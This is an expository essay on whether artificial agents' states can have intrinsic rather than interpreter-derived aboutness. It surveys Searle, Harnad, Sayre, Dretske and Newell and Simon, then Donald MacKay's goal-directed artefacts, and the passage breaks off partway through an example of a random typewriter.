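# Intrinsic Intentionality in Artificial Agents

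## What it means for a machine's state to be about something

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the examples of a belief about icebergs and a film about Paris; icebergs and Paris themselves are not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing. Medieval philosophers used it as a technical term, and Franz Brentano revived it in 1874, claiming that all mental phenomena and no physical phenomena have this property.

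Suppose a delivery robot has a sensor that sets one memory cell to 1 whenever a door ahead is shut, and the engineers' manual labels that cell "door closed". Nobody disputes that the label is apt and the cell is useful. Philosophers disagree about whether the cell would still be about the door if the manual were destroyed and the engineers forgot what it said. Perhaps it would, because of something that goes on in and around the robot. Or perhaps it would be only a small electric charge, which a reader could interpret equally well as "door closed" or as something else.

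### Aboutness, vehicle and content

A state has intentionality if it is about something, whether or not it is an intention. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, points out that a belief that the weather is dreary is as good an example as an intention to finish an article. Whether the robot's cell has intentionality is therefore a separate question from whether the robot has plans.

Aboutness is an odd relation because, unlike sitting on a chair, it doesn't require its object to exist. People have held beliefs about phlogiston, the substance that early chemists supposed to escape from burning things. It also matters how a person thinks of the object. Someone may believe that Hesperus is shining and doubt that Phosphorus is, although both are names for Venus. Philosophers therefore separate a state's content, what it represents to be so, from its reference, the thing in the world that it picks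 out, if there is one. On the usual view, the name "Zeus" has a content but no reference.

Content is also distinct from its vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. In the robot, the vehicle is the charged cell, and the content, if it has one, is that the door is closed. Everyday language blurs this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes that "belief" can name either a person's state or the content of that state. An engineer can measure the vehicle with a voltmeter but cannot determine the content from the reading. When a process handles a vehicle by its form alone, as a computer handles a stored bit pattern, the vehicle is a token. Whether the token is about anything remains an open question.

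The puzzle is how a state inside a system can be about something outside it. In the encyclopedia's example, Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist, though she has never seen him. Her belief is a state of Ava, yet being about Jospin is essential to it, and he may be very far away. The robot's cell raises the same puzzle on a smaller scale, since the charge is in the robot and the door is in the corridor.

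### A sentence, a belief and a thermostat

The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon. Dennett and Haugeland attribute this to the marks' role in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate them. This is derived intentionality, the aboutness a thing has only because people use it or read it in a certain way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts pictures and signposts in the same class. People who use or read things in this way are external interpreters, and so is any device outside a system that assigns meanings to the system's states.

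Speaks sets out a well-known attempt to explain exactly how language borrows its aboutness from minds. On this account, a speaker means something by an utterance by intending the audience to form a certain belief through recognising that intention. An expression's meaning in a community is whatever its members mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics reply that people also use language in private thought, and that they sometimes converse without any such intention. Even so, most philosophers agree that the aboutness of language is somehow explained by the aboutness of minds.

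A belief seems different, because nobody has to read Ava's belief for it to be about Jospin. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality*, the philosopher John Searle grounds the derived aboutness of words in the more basic aboutness of the mind or brain. Speaks defines original intentionality as intentionality that other intentional phenomena do not explain. Under that definition, it may still have an explanation in terms that do not mention aboutness, such as causes or biological functions, and Speaks reports that most recent theorists expect one.

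In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, closing an electrical contact that fires the boiler. People say that the thermostat "wants" to keep the room at 20 degrees. Moisl's *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning* follows Searle in treating this as derived intentionality, a habit of speech among observers. The householder, after all, chose the 20 degrees. But unlike ink on a page, the bending strip changes the temperature of the room whether or not anyone is watching. A thermostat is about the simplest example of a goal-directed system, one that compares its situation with a target and selects action to reduce the mismatch. It is far from obvious how much this should count towards intrinsic intentionality.

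Cleverness alone seems to do little to give a machine original intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland imagine an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were communicating with someone, but the machine is still a tool, and its answers are about the world only because people use it to serve their own goals. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument". Dennett has since denied that even human thoughts have original intentionality, a view that *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) rejects.

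The word "derived" is also ambiguous. *Symbols, Computation* (2012) distinguishes intentionality that is causally derived from someone else's from intentionality that is conceptually dependent on it. A teacher may cause a pupil to believe that Napoleon died in 1821, but the belief is the pupil's own, and its content remains even if the teacher forgets the date. The meaning of written words is conceptually dependent, because to say what they mean is just to say what people mean by them. The states of a machine that engineers built are certainly causally derived, but they would be mere tokens only if their content were conceptually dependent, as the meaning of written words is.

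### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Van Moer (2006) complains that the literature has no strict definition of "intrinsic intentionality" and that many philosophers confuse it with "original intentionality". The complaint is fair, because the term is used for at least three different properties, and a machine might have one without the others.

Here, a state's aboutness is intrinsic if it does not come from anyone's interpretation of the state. This is also called original intentionality, and its opposite is derived intentionality.

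Philosophers also call a property intrinsic when it depends only on what is inside the thing that has it. Mass is intrinsic in this sense, but weight is not, because it depends on the planet nearby. If aboutness were intrinsic in this sense, two exact physical duplicates would have states with the same content wherever they were. This is a much stronger requirement than having content without an interpreter, and it does not follow from it. A moon's being in orbit depends on a planet outside it but not on any astronomer, and aboutness could be similar. On one widely held view, Ava could not have her thought about Jospin unless Jospin existed, so the thought's content depends on something outside her, although she needs no reader to have it. Likewise, the robot's cell might be about the door only because the robot's sensors, wheels and past dealings with doors relate it to the world, and these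 relations do not involve anyone's interpretation.

Some writers also use "intrinsic" for the aboutness of conscious states, those that it feels like something to be in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* treats it as an open question whether consciousness and intentionality depend on each other or are separate. Most philosophers accept that solving the problem of intentionality would not by itself solve the problem of consciousness. Defining "intrinsic" to require consciousness would either rule out present machines by definition or turn the debate into a question about consciousness.

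Van Moer adds that a thing's intentionality can be partly intrinsic and partly relative to an observer, though the two are usually treated as exclusive alternatives. The robot's cell might be about an obstacle ahead regardless of any observer, but about "the fire door on level two" only for the staff who read the log.

### What an account has to deliver

Anyone who claims that a machine's state is intrinsically about something must first specify what it is about. Showing that the state correlates with something in the world is not enough, because it may correlate with several things at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a galvanometer, an instrument whose needle moves with electric current. A law of nature ties current to voltage difference, so the needle indicates both. Yet a person can believe that current is flowing without having any belief about voltage.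 An account of intrinsic content must likewise explain why the robot's cell represents a closed door and not also a pattern of reflected light or a certain voltage in the sensor. Teleosemantics, one family of theories, tries to explain this by the state's function.

The account must also allow for error. As a natural sign, smoke means fire only if there was a fire, so it cannot be wrong about it. A belief or a sentence can be about something and still get it wrong, which is called misrepresentation. Many philosophers hold that anything that can represent must also be able to misrepresent. Error requires a norm, a standard by which a state or action counts as right or wrong, good or bad, for the system.

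Dennett and Haugeland use an American drinks machine to show how easily the norm that makes a state correct or mistaken can belong to somebody else. The machine goes into a certain state when it accepts a U.S. quarter. It goes into the same state for a Panamanian quarter-balboa made between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck those coins from the same stock. In Ohio, accepting a balboa is a mistake. If the owners move the machine to Panama, accepting a balboa becomes correct and accepting a U.S. quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and only the owners' purpose determines which of its states are mistakes. If a robot's mistakes were mistakes only in this way, its intentionality would be derived, however many mistakes it made.

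A further demand is that a state's meaning must help cause what the system does. A paperweight with the word "London" painted on it is about London, but it holds papers down by its weight, and the word has no effect. Moisl makes the same complaint about computer programs. The programmer's symbols have meanings, but once a computer runs the program they are physical tokens that act on one another, and their meanings have no effect. Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for arranging Chinese characters that he does not understand, illustrates the point. Moisl's working assumption is that a physical system has original intentionality only if intentionality is a causal factor in how the system operates. This condition is hard to meet because the voltage in a cell seems to produce all of the cell's effects by itself. An account has to show that the cell has those effects because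 of the same relation to doors that makes it about doors.

The state's meaning must also not depend on a reader who interprets it. The most obvious such reader is an engineer with a manual, but another part of the machine can play the same role. If the robot's cell means "door closed" because a planning module interprets it that way, we still have to explain how the planning module can interpret anything. Defining the symbol with other symbols leaves the same problem, just as a person who knows no Chinese cannot learn what a Chinese word means from an all-Chinese dictionary. Researchers use the term symbol grounding for the task of connecting a system's symbols to the world so that their meaning does not depend on other symbols or on a reader.

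It is difficult to explain how a machine's state can be about something without an interpreter and also be capable of error. If a state is about whatever it correlates with, no interpreter is needed, but error is hard to explain. The owner's purposes can provide a standard for error, but then the owner is the interpreter. Meeting both demands requires a source of norms that is neither the device's physics alone nor an outside observer.

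### Donald MacKay

Donald M. MacKay (1922–1987) came to the problem from engineering. He trained as a physicist and worked on radar during the Second World War. In his 1986 Gifford Lectures, quoted in *The Ratio Club* (Husbands and Holland, 2008), he recalled designing artificial sense organs for the devices that aimed naval guns, and studying how circuits could simulate outside events in order to guide ships, aircraft and missiles. He then took a doctorate at King's College London, when newspapers were calling the first digital computers "electronic brains". MacKay built analogue computers, which represent quantities by continuously varying voltages. He was sure that the brain was not a digital computer, and he doubted that it was an analogue one in the usual sense. In 1949 he joined the Ratio Club, a London dining club where young biologists, engineers and mathematicians, including Alan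 Turing, discussed brains and machines. He was its youngest member, according to *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012). A year in the Chicago laboratory of the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch in 1951 completed his move into brain science, and he later founded the Department of Communication and Neuroscience at Keele University.

MacKay's career led naturally to a question about meaning. The designer of a gun-aiming device can say what each voltage stands for because the designer chose the scale, but nobody chose the scale for a brain. Claude Shannon's information theory didn't help, because it measured information without regard to what messages mean. MacKay published a rival version in 1950 that tried to account for meaning. The American Scientific Affiliation's bibliography of his work also lists a 1951 paper on "mindlike" behaviour in artefacts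 and a 1956 paper on the problem of knowledge for automata.

MacKay's answer starts from a system's conditional readiness, which is what it would do in each circumstance that might arise. He adds that a system can build up organisers, internal routines developed by trial and error to match recurrent demands from its environment. A robot that has run into closed doors often enough to learn to slow down and turn when one is ahead would have an organiser for closed doors, regardless of how its manual labels its memory cells.

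## Why symbols in a program seem to need an interpreter

In the 1950s, while MacKay was asking how a brain state could have a meaning, other researchers were writing programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles by rearranging symbols. Their work grew into the field of artificial intelligence, and many of them came to believe that people also think by rearranging symbols. Critics objected that the symbols in a program mean something only to the people who write and use it. If they are right, the delivery robot's "door closed" cell would lose its meaning if the manual were lost, no matter how clever the program was.

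### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), is the classic statement of the symbolic approach to AI. It defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns, called symbols, which can be combined into larger structures called expressions, along with processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. In this sense, a computer interprets a stored instruction by running it, without a human reader.

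Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They offer this as an empirical claim comparable to the germ theory of disease, and say they know of no purely logical way to demonstrate it. Their evidence was twenty years of programs for chess, puzzles and language, along with computer models of how people solve problems while thinking aloud. They also argue that no rival theory was specific enough to compete.

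Newell and Simon knew that moving tokens around does not by itself give them meaning. In their history, logicians first made progress by treating logic as a game with meaningless tokens, and the zeroes and ones in Alan Turing's model of a computer stood for nothing. They say that designation arrived only in 1956, with list processing. In a list-processing program, a memory cell can hold the address of another list, so the pattern in the cell gives the machine access to that list. Colleagues kept asking where the actual data were, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating other symbol structures.

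Within the computer, this kind of designation needs no external interpreter, because the address leads to the right list whether or not an engineer can read it. But that list is another structure in the same memory. A chess program's expressions give it access to a stored board, and they would do so even if no wooden board existed. Newell and Simon's definition extends to outside objects, since they say that a symbol system exists in a wider world, but running a program does not guarantee that the machine will affect or depend on anything in that world. A symbol's shape does not determine what it designates either, because Newell and Simon require that a symbol can designate any expression.

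### Fodor's computational theory of mind

The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied a similar idea to belief and reasoning. On his theory, Ava believes that Jospin is a Socialist because her brain contains a token with that meaning, and the token plays the role of a belief rather than, say, a wish. Tokens combine much as words do in a sentence, and thinking is computation over these tokens that depends only on their form.

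Formal logic shows why a process that responds only to form might still produce sensible thought. A machine can follow the rule "from a string of the form *A and B*, write *A*" without any information about what A and B stand for, yet whenever the first string is true, so is the second. With enough rules like this, a physical process can manipulate tokens in ways that fit their meanings. Much of the theory's appeal was that it suggested how beliefs could cause other beliefs in ways that make sense.

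The theory also needs the tokens to mean something. As Schweizer explains, Fodor thinks the cognitive level of description differs from all others because it treats a system's states as representations. Fodor also reverses the usual order of explanation. *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* (Horst, 1996) quotes his view that mental representations have meaning first, beliefs inherit it from them, and sentences presumably inherit it from the beliefs they express. But this doesn't explain where mental representations get their meaning, and neither do rules that respond only to form.

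### One program with three readings

The difficulty arises even in a very small program that keeps a number N and reads a series of tokens, each either P or Q.

```
N = 0
repeat:
    take the next token
    if it is P and N is less than 3, add 1 to N
    if it is Q and N is more than 0, subtract 1 from N
    if N is 3, put out X; otherwise put out Y
```

Suppose one engineer thinks the program manages a car park with three spaces. Another thinks it manages a library card that allows three loans. A third agrees with the first that it manages the car park, but thinks N is the number of free spaces.

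| In the program | Car park, counting cars | Library card | Car park, counting free spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | cars inside | books on loan | free spaces |
| P | a car comes to the entrance | the borrower asks for a book | the exit gate opens |
| Q | the exit gate opens | the library recalls a book | a car comes to the entrance |
| X | "full" | "limit reached" | "empty" |
| Y | "spaces left" | "may borrow" | "cars inside" |

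If the machine receives P, P, Q, P, P, then N becomes 1, 2, 1, 2 and then 3, and the machine outputs Y four times and then X. The first engineer says that two cars came in, one left and two more came in, so the car park is full. The librarian says that the borrower took out two books, returned one and took out two more, so the borrower has reached the limit. The third engineer says that the car park started full, two cars left, one came in and two more left, so it is now empty.

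All three readings are consistent in a strict sense. Let δ(n, t) be the number that the machine moves to when it has number n and receives token t. A reading I assigns a situation to each number and an event to each token. Let E(s, e) be the situation that results when event e happens in situation s. The reading is consistent if, for every n and t,

I(δ(n, t)) = E(I(n), I(t)).

Running the machine and then interpreting the result gives the same answer as interpreting the starting state and then working out what would happen in the situation it describes. This holds even at the limits of N. When N is 3, another P changes nothing under any of the engineers' interpretations: a full car park turns the next car away, the library refuses a fourth book, and opening the exit of an empty car park lets nobody out. So no run of the program could show that one engineer is right and the others are wrong.

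The three readings still share some arithmetic, since each involves counting up to three and back. Egan's *How to think about mental content* distinguishes a computational state's mathematical content from its cognitive content, and the three readings have the same mathematical content but different subject matter. But voltages do not always determine even the mathematical content. An electronic gate whose output is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high means "true". If high means "false", its output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate computes "or".

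The argument from reinterpretation runs as follows:

1. The program, and the sequence of tokens going in and out, are the same on all three readings.
2. The readings give the tokens different contents.
3. Therefore the program and the sequence of tokens do not determine the tokens' contents.

This argument is sound, but it does not show that the tokens could mean just anything. The program cannot be a full model of chess, for example, because N takes only four values and chess has far more positions. A larger program that also tracked number plates and parking charges would rule out the library. It still wouldn't pick out one particular car park, since the same program could serve an identical one in another town.

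The argument also doesn't show that a person has to determine what the tokens mean. It leaves out what causes a P to arrive and what happens when the machine outputs an X, and these facts might determine the tokens' meanings without anyone interpreting them.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) is the best-known attack on the idea that a program is enough for understanding. Searle had in mind programs such as Roger Schank's, which answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, even though the story doesn't say. Some researchers claimed that a program understood the story if it gave the same answer.

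Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People pass in papers of Chinese characters. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules to work out which characters to pass back. The papers coming in are stories and questions, though he doesn't know this, and the papers he passes out are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that in the room he does everything a computer running the program would do and still doesn't understand any Chinese, so running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

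According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like a computer's central processor, and the whole system of man, rule book and papers understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

Searle's answer is too quick. If the man has memorised the rules, there may be two systems in one body, an English speaker and a Chinese speaker, and the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese is little evidence about what the other understands. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in the second system is that the right answers come out, which is the kind of evidence in dispute. He has a point, because the systems reply gives no positive reason to credit the system with understanding. But the reply does show that "nothing here understands"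 does not follow from "the man does not understand".

Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with cameras and motors, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle notes that by adding causal relations with the world, they concede that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but to him they are all just more shapes. This leaves open whether the characters could be about hamburgers because of their connections with hamburgers, even if he doesn't know of those connections.

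### Dictionaries and codes

"The Symbol Grounding Problem" (Stevan Harnad, 1990) asks how a symbol's meaning could belong to the system itself rather than be parasitic on the meanings in people's heads. Harnad imagines two people trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The first already speaks another language. Learning this way would be very hard but perhaps possible, just as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on languages and a world they already knew. The second has no language, and would go from one meaningless string to another without ever reaching a meaning. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in the second person's position.

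Harnad argued that a purely symbolic program connects its symbols only to other symbols, and that such connections convey meaning only to someone who already understands some of the symbols. He concluded that the symbols mean nothing to the program itself, even if its programmers can interpret all of them. He proposed tying the most basic symbols to a capacity for sorting sensory input into categories, so he did not think the problem affected every possible machine.

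The psychologist Mark Bickhard makes a more general objection. He and Loren Terveen argue in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995) that much of AI treats all representation as encoding. Morse code is an example of encoding. Three dots can stand for the letter S because the people who use the code already know what S is and have agreed on the dots. The code puts existing content into a form that is easier to send down a wire, but it creates no new content.

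The problem arises with a system's most basic encodings, which it does not define in terms of others. Suppose "X" is one of them. If another encoding specifies what "X" stands for, then "X" is not basic. If only "X" itself specifies it, the system has just the empty statement that "X" stands for whatever "X" stands for. An outside engineer could specify it, but then the engineer supplies the content. Bickhard concludes that not all representation can be encoding. His own theory starts from what a system can do and what it anticipates will result.

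Bickhard doesn't think adding a sensor solves the problem. Like the galvanometer's needle, a sensor's state corresponds to several things at once, and an engineer can choose one of them and treat it as what the state encodes. But the system has only the state, which doesn't determine which correspondence matters. Bickhard's objection is therefore broader than Harnad's, because it applies to a robot as much as to a program with no connection to the world.

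### Sayre and his commentators

Sayre (1986), in *Intentionality and information processing*, asked what makes the brain's information processing semantic, and argued that the computational approach has no coherent answer. Horst quotes the main steps of the argument. Computation is by definition formal, and no formal system has meaning apart from interpretation. Any meaning that a computer's symbols have comes from its programmers and users. Their interpretations are facts about how people use the computer, but the computational theory compares the mind to the computer itself, so the comparison cannot explain how thoughts have meaning.

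Horst finds a confusion in one version of this argument. In "formal symbol manipulation", the word "formal" describes the manipulation, not the symbols. It means only that the manipulation does not depend on what the symbols mean, so the symbols may still have meanings. Geometry can be formal in this sense and still be about space. If Searle and Sayre were arguing that computers by definition work only on meaningless symbols, they were mistaken.

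They may instead have meant that symbols always get their meaning from minds. This objection succeeds only if every possible symbol gets its meaning from something else that already has that meaning, and thoughts do not. Horst finds evidence for the weaker claim that familiar symbols, such as inscriptions, utterances and symbols in computers, get their meaning this way. Fodor can accept this and reply that symbols in the brain are different. Horst adds that Fodor's side then has the real burden of explaining how symbols in the brain get their meaning. Much of the computational theory's appeal came from actual computers, which seemed to prove that meaning and formal processing can go together. If the meaning in those computers comes from their users, the proof is weaker than it looked.

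Sayre's own proposal drew on the mathematics of communication. He suggested that a visual representation is a pattern of activity in the brain's cortex that constantly adjusts as the scene changes, keeping enough mutual information with an object to guide perception. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Sayre also speculated about how mechanical systems might process meaning, so he was not arguing that machines never could.

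The amount of information in a signal does not determine what the signal is about. In *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* (2003), Adams gives the example of a company that chooses one of eight equally likely candidates. Choosing Susan generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. If a clerk mistakenly writes "Tony" on the employment form, the form also generates 3 bits, but none of them are about who got the job. Sayre's proposal therefore relies mainly on the constant adjustment and the control of perception to tie a pattern to one object.

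*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Sayre's article with commentaries, including Dennett's *Engineering's baby* (1986), one by the philosopher Fred Dretske, and one in which MacKay presents his own alternative. Sayre had already criticised what he called Dretske's "causal theory" of information in 1983. Both wanted to explain meaning through information, but Dretske's theory concerns the content of particular signals. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) identifies that content with the condition at the source on which the signal lawfully depends. Information of this kind is objective and needs no reader, and Dretske thinks it already has the kind of aboutness that an account of cognition needs.

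Dennett holds that not even human thoughts have original intentionality, which also threatens Sayre's argument. If he is right, the fact that a computer's symbols depend on interpretation for their meaning does not distinguish it from a brain. Sayre's premises about computers could still be true, but they would no longer show that the computer is a poor model of the mind.

### Calling a token a "plan"

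Programmers give names to the parts of their programs, and the names can make the parts look more meaningful than they are. Suppose the delivery robot's program contains a list called "plan". Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, points out that representation by symbols is a three-part relation in which X represents Y for Z, where Z is a person or group of people. The name shows that, for the programmer, the list represents a plan. It doesn't show that the list represents anything for the robot, which would drive the same way if the programmer renamed the list "G0034". In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott suggested that a programmer who has called a routine "UNDERSTAND" should give it a meaningless name and see whether anybody still believes that it understands.

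Avoiding the word "representation" does not settle the matter either. Müller mainly discusses the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built robots from layers of simple control circuits and proposed to do without representation. One robot, Allen, had separate layers for avoiding obstacles, wandering and exploring distant places. Brooks said the most one could say of such systems was that one process passes a number to another. Yet he also described Allen's sonar readings as representing repulsive forces, and said that another robot, Toto, had a map and a sense of where it was on the map. Müller concludes that Brooks's robots have about as much representation, or as little, as traditional AI, and that they differ from it by lacking a central controller.

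Müller leaves open whether every representation needs somebody for whom it represents. He borrows the example of the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree beside a sign saying that if the rock is wet, it is raining, and if the rock is swinging, it is windy. The rock carries information about the weather, as any rock would, but a thermometer seems different because its makers gave it the job of showing the temperature. Philosophers such as Dretske and Ruth Millikan hope to find jobs of this kind in nature. On their view, a state in a frog's brain represents a fly because it has the biological function of helping the frog catch flies, and no person has to read it.

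MacKay had been working on the difference between responding to words and understanding them since at least the 1960s. In *Computers and Comprehension*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Kochen, MacKay and colleagues (1964) hold that a system needs something equivalent to an internal model of whatever it understands. They add that a system needs something equivalent to an internal model of communication to understand the difference between a description of a state of affairs and a symptom of it. A cough is a symptom of a cold, while the sentence "I have a cold" describes one. A machine could respond to both by handing over a tissue, without registering that in one case somebody had told it something.

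In the same year MacKay wrote a RAND memorandum, "Linguistic and non-linguistic 'understanding' of linguistic tokens". The distinction in its title fits the tissue machine well, since the machine responds usefully to the sentence but treats the words like any other noise that goes with colds. The machine lacks a model of communication, and a program that only exchanged words for other words would lack a model of colds as well. However, an internal model also consists of internal states, so anyone who requires one still has to explain what makes it a model of colds and not of something else with the same structure.

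### What sensors and use can settle

A defender of the computational theory can accept much of this and still reply that the critics have examined programs in isolation. Suppose an engineer installs the counting program in a car park. A pressure plate at the entrance sends a P whenever a car enters, and a plate at the exit sends a Q whenever one leaves. When N reaches 3, the X lights a "full" sign and lowers a barrier. The library reading is still consistent with the program, but it is now a poor account of the machine, because books have no effect on any of its tokens. The reading on which N counts free spaces also fails, because N goes up when cars enter.

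According to this reply, a token's meaning depends partly on what reliably causes it and partly on how the system uses it, as when N = 3 lowers the barrier. Newell and Simon's definition of designation already includes both, because it requires that the system affect an object or behave in ways that depend on the object. So the installed machine's tokens are connected to cars, and they would stay connected even if the manual were lost and the engineer forgot everything about the machine.

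The reply answers the argument from reinterpretation, which concerned only the program and its sequence of tokens. It also answers Sayre's claim about computers considered in and by themselves, since a machine with sensors is not a computer by itself. Harnad's dictionary argument no longer applies in its original form, though he warned against assuming that engineers could simply attach sensors to a finished symbol system. Detecting a car with a pressure plate is easy, but reliably picking out horses, or promises, is much harder. This is an engineering problem, however, and a machine could in principle solve it.

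The reply also weakens Searle's answer to the robot reply. Searle objects that the man in the robot doesn't know that some of his characters come from a camera pointed at a hamburger. But if causal connections fix what the characters are about, the man doesn't need to know about those connections, any more than a single nerve cell in Ava's brain needs to know about Jospin. Searle's thought experiment still supports the view that such a robot might lack conscious understanding, but that is a different question from whether its states are about anything. He is also right that anyone who gives the robot reply has abandoned the claim that the program alone is enough.

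Bickhard's objection is harder to answer. Its strongest form seems to require too much. If a system had to know what its states correspond to before they could represent anything, it would already need to represent those things, and people would face the same regress. A more modest version avoids this problem. The entrance plate's signal corresponds to a car, a heavy weight and a change of current in a wire. The computationalist has to explain why P represents the car without appealing to the engineer's wish to count cars.

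Dretske's theory of information makes this problem more exact. As Adams sets it out, a signal r carries the information that s is F when two conditions hold:

- given r and what the receiver already knows, the probability that s is F is 1;
- given only what the receiver already knows, that probability is less than 1.

Suppose a heavily loaded trolley can also set off the plate. Then P no longer guarantees that a car has come in, so by this definition it doesn't carry that information. At most it carries the information that a car or a heavy trolley has come in, which is true when the trolley arrives. Information in this sense can never be false, so it cannot by itself explain how P could wrongly represent a trolley as a car.

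Dretske adds functions to information partly for this reason, and Fodor proposes that some causal connections depend on others, and that this dependence shows which connection fixes the content. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that neither proposal achieves what its author hoped, and that Dretske's appeal to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible. Even if one of them could be repaired, Müller's question about whom a token represents for would still apply to the car park. When three trolleys have gone in and the barrier comes down on an empty car park, the owner loses money and the drivers complain, but the machine keeps running as before and never treats the lowered barrier as a mistake.

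## MacKay's goal-directed system and how it represents its surroundings

In 1986, the year before he died, MacKay published "Intrinsic versus Contrived Intentionality", a short commentary on Sayre. The title contrasts aboutness that belongs to a system with aboutness that somebody has arranged for it. MacKay had been designing artificial organisms on paper since about 1950, and those designs make the contrast more concrete. Sayre explained a visual representation as a pattern of brain activity that keeps adjusting to an object. MacKay's designs also rely on continual adjustment, but they start from a system with a goal. The system has to act to reach its goal, and its surroundings determine which actions will work. MacKay looked for representation in the way the system's activity comes to fit those surroundings.

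In *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, a talk given in November 1950, MacKay asked how far an artificial organism could in principle parallel human activity, especially the activity from which we infer that other people have minds. He set aside the popular comparison between brains and computing machines, and he did not offer his organism as a detailed model of the brain. He avoided the word "machine" and used "artefact", which left open whether the organism could form its own purposes. MacKay (1953) explains in *From Mechanism to Mind* that people had come to use "machine" for a servile device that carries out its designer's purposes and cannot form any of its own.

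### The control loop

MacKay begins with a thermostat that switches off an electric heater when the mercury in a thermometer rises to a preset level. If someone raises that level, the heater comes on at once and the room settles at the new temperature. MacKay says the system's basic goal is for the mercury's level to match the preset one. He calls the thermometer's signals feedback because they return to the heater from its field of action, the part of the world that the heater affects.

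The same principle works for any machine that has receptors to register how far it is from its goal and a way to calculate what to try next. Guided missiles already used it to pursue targets that dodged.

Suppose an engineer builds a small battery-powered rover along these lines and leaves it in a room with one lamp. A solar panel on the rover's back charges the battery, but only when the rover is one metre from the lamp. If the rover moves any closer, it hits the lamp's heavy base, where the panel gets no light. Each metre of travel uses one point of charge.

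| Part of the loop | In the rover |
|---|---|
| Field of action | the room, the lamp and the rover's own battery |
| Indication of the present state | a charge meter, a left and a right light sensor, a bumper switch and a wheel counter |
| Goal | a charge reading of 80 |
| Comparison | a circuit that subtracts the charge reading from 80 |
| Repertoire | turn left, turn right, advance one metre, reverse one metre, wait |
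| Selection | a circuit that picks one act from the repertoire |
| Feedback | the new readings that follow each act |

When the charge reading is 30, the comparison gives a mismatch of 50, which switches on the selection circuit. If the left sensor reads 9 and the right sensor 6, the circuit picks "turn left". The turn brings both readings to 9, and the circuit picks "advance". Each act changes the readings, which lead to the next act. Once the panel starts charging, the circuit picks "wait", the mismatch shrinks, and the search stops when the charge reading reaches 80. MacKay continued to work with such loops, notably in two 1956 papers, "The Epistemological Problem for Automata" and "Towards an Information-Flow Model of Human Behaviour".

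The machine compares two things inside itself. If you hold a warm hand round the thermostat's thermometer, the heater goes off, however cold the room is. If the rover's meter sticks at 80, the rover will sit in the dark until its battery is flat. The loop keeps the battery charged only because the meter usually follows the charge, so a description of the loop that leaves out the battery and the lamp cannot explain why the rover keeps running.

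### Codes that a designer supplies

A missile's calculator already represents its field of action in one sense, since electrical quantities inside it correspond to distances and speeds. MacKay extends the idea to facts of any kind with a code modelled on the game of twenty questions. The designer lists yes-or-no questions, and each fact gets a number whose digits, 1 or 0, are the answers. The artefact can then draw conclusions by doing arithmetic on these numbers. MacKay thought this method was ideal for exact information of limited variety, and that it would allow an artefact to hold a conversation on a suitable subject such as chess.

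An engineer could give the rover a code with one digit for each of three questions: is a lamp in view, is it on the left, and is it within three metres? The number 110 would then mean that a lamp is in view, on the left and more than three metres away. But the engineer chose the questions. If somebody replaces the lamp with one that flashes, the rover has no digit for flashing and no way to create one. The same digits would also fit some other list of questions equally well. This is a very clear case of contrived intentionality, and it would still be one if the list were longer.

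MacKay had a different complaint about the coded artefact, which is that it is deterministic. Two identical copies with the same information would always do the same thing. One remedy would be to add some randomness to such a machine. MacKay preferred to start with an artefact that acts more or less at random and let the results of its activity make that activity more orderly.

### How random activity becomes organised

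MacKay illustrates this with an imaginary typewriter whose 5,000 keys each print a whole English word. A mechanism that strikes the keys at random prints nonsense. It would do better if the words already printed changed the probability of each possible next word, so that after "eaten my" it favoured words for food. If 50 of the 5,000 words name foods, a random strike prints a food word one time in a hundred. Making each food key 99 times as likely to be struck as each non-food key raises that chance to one half.

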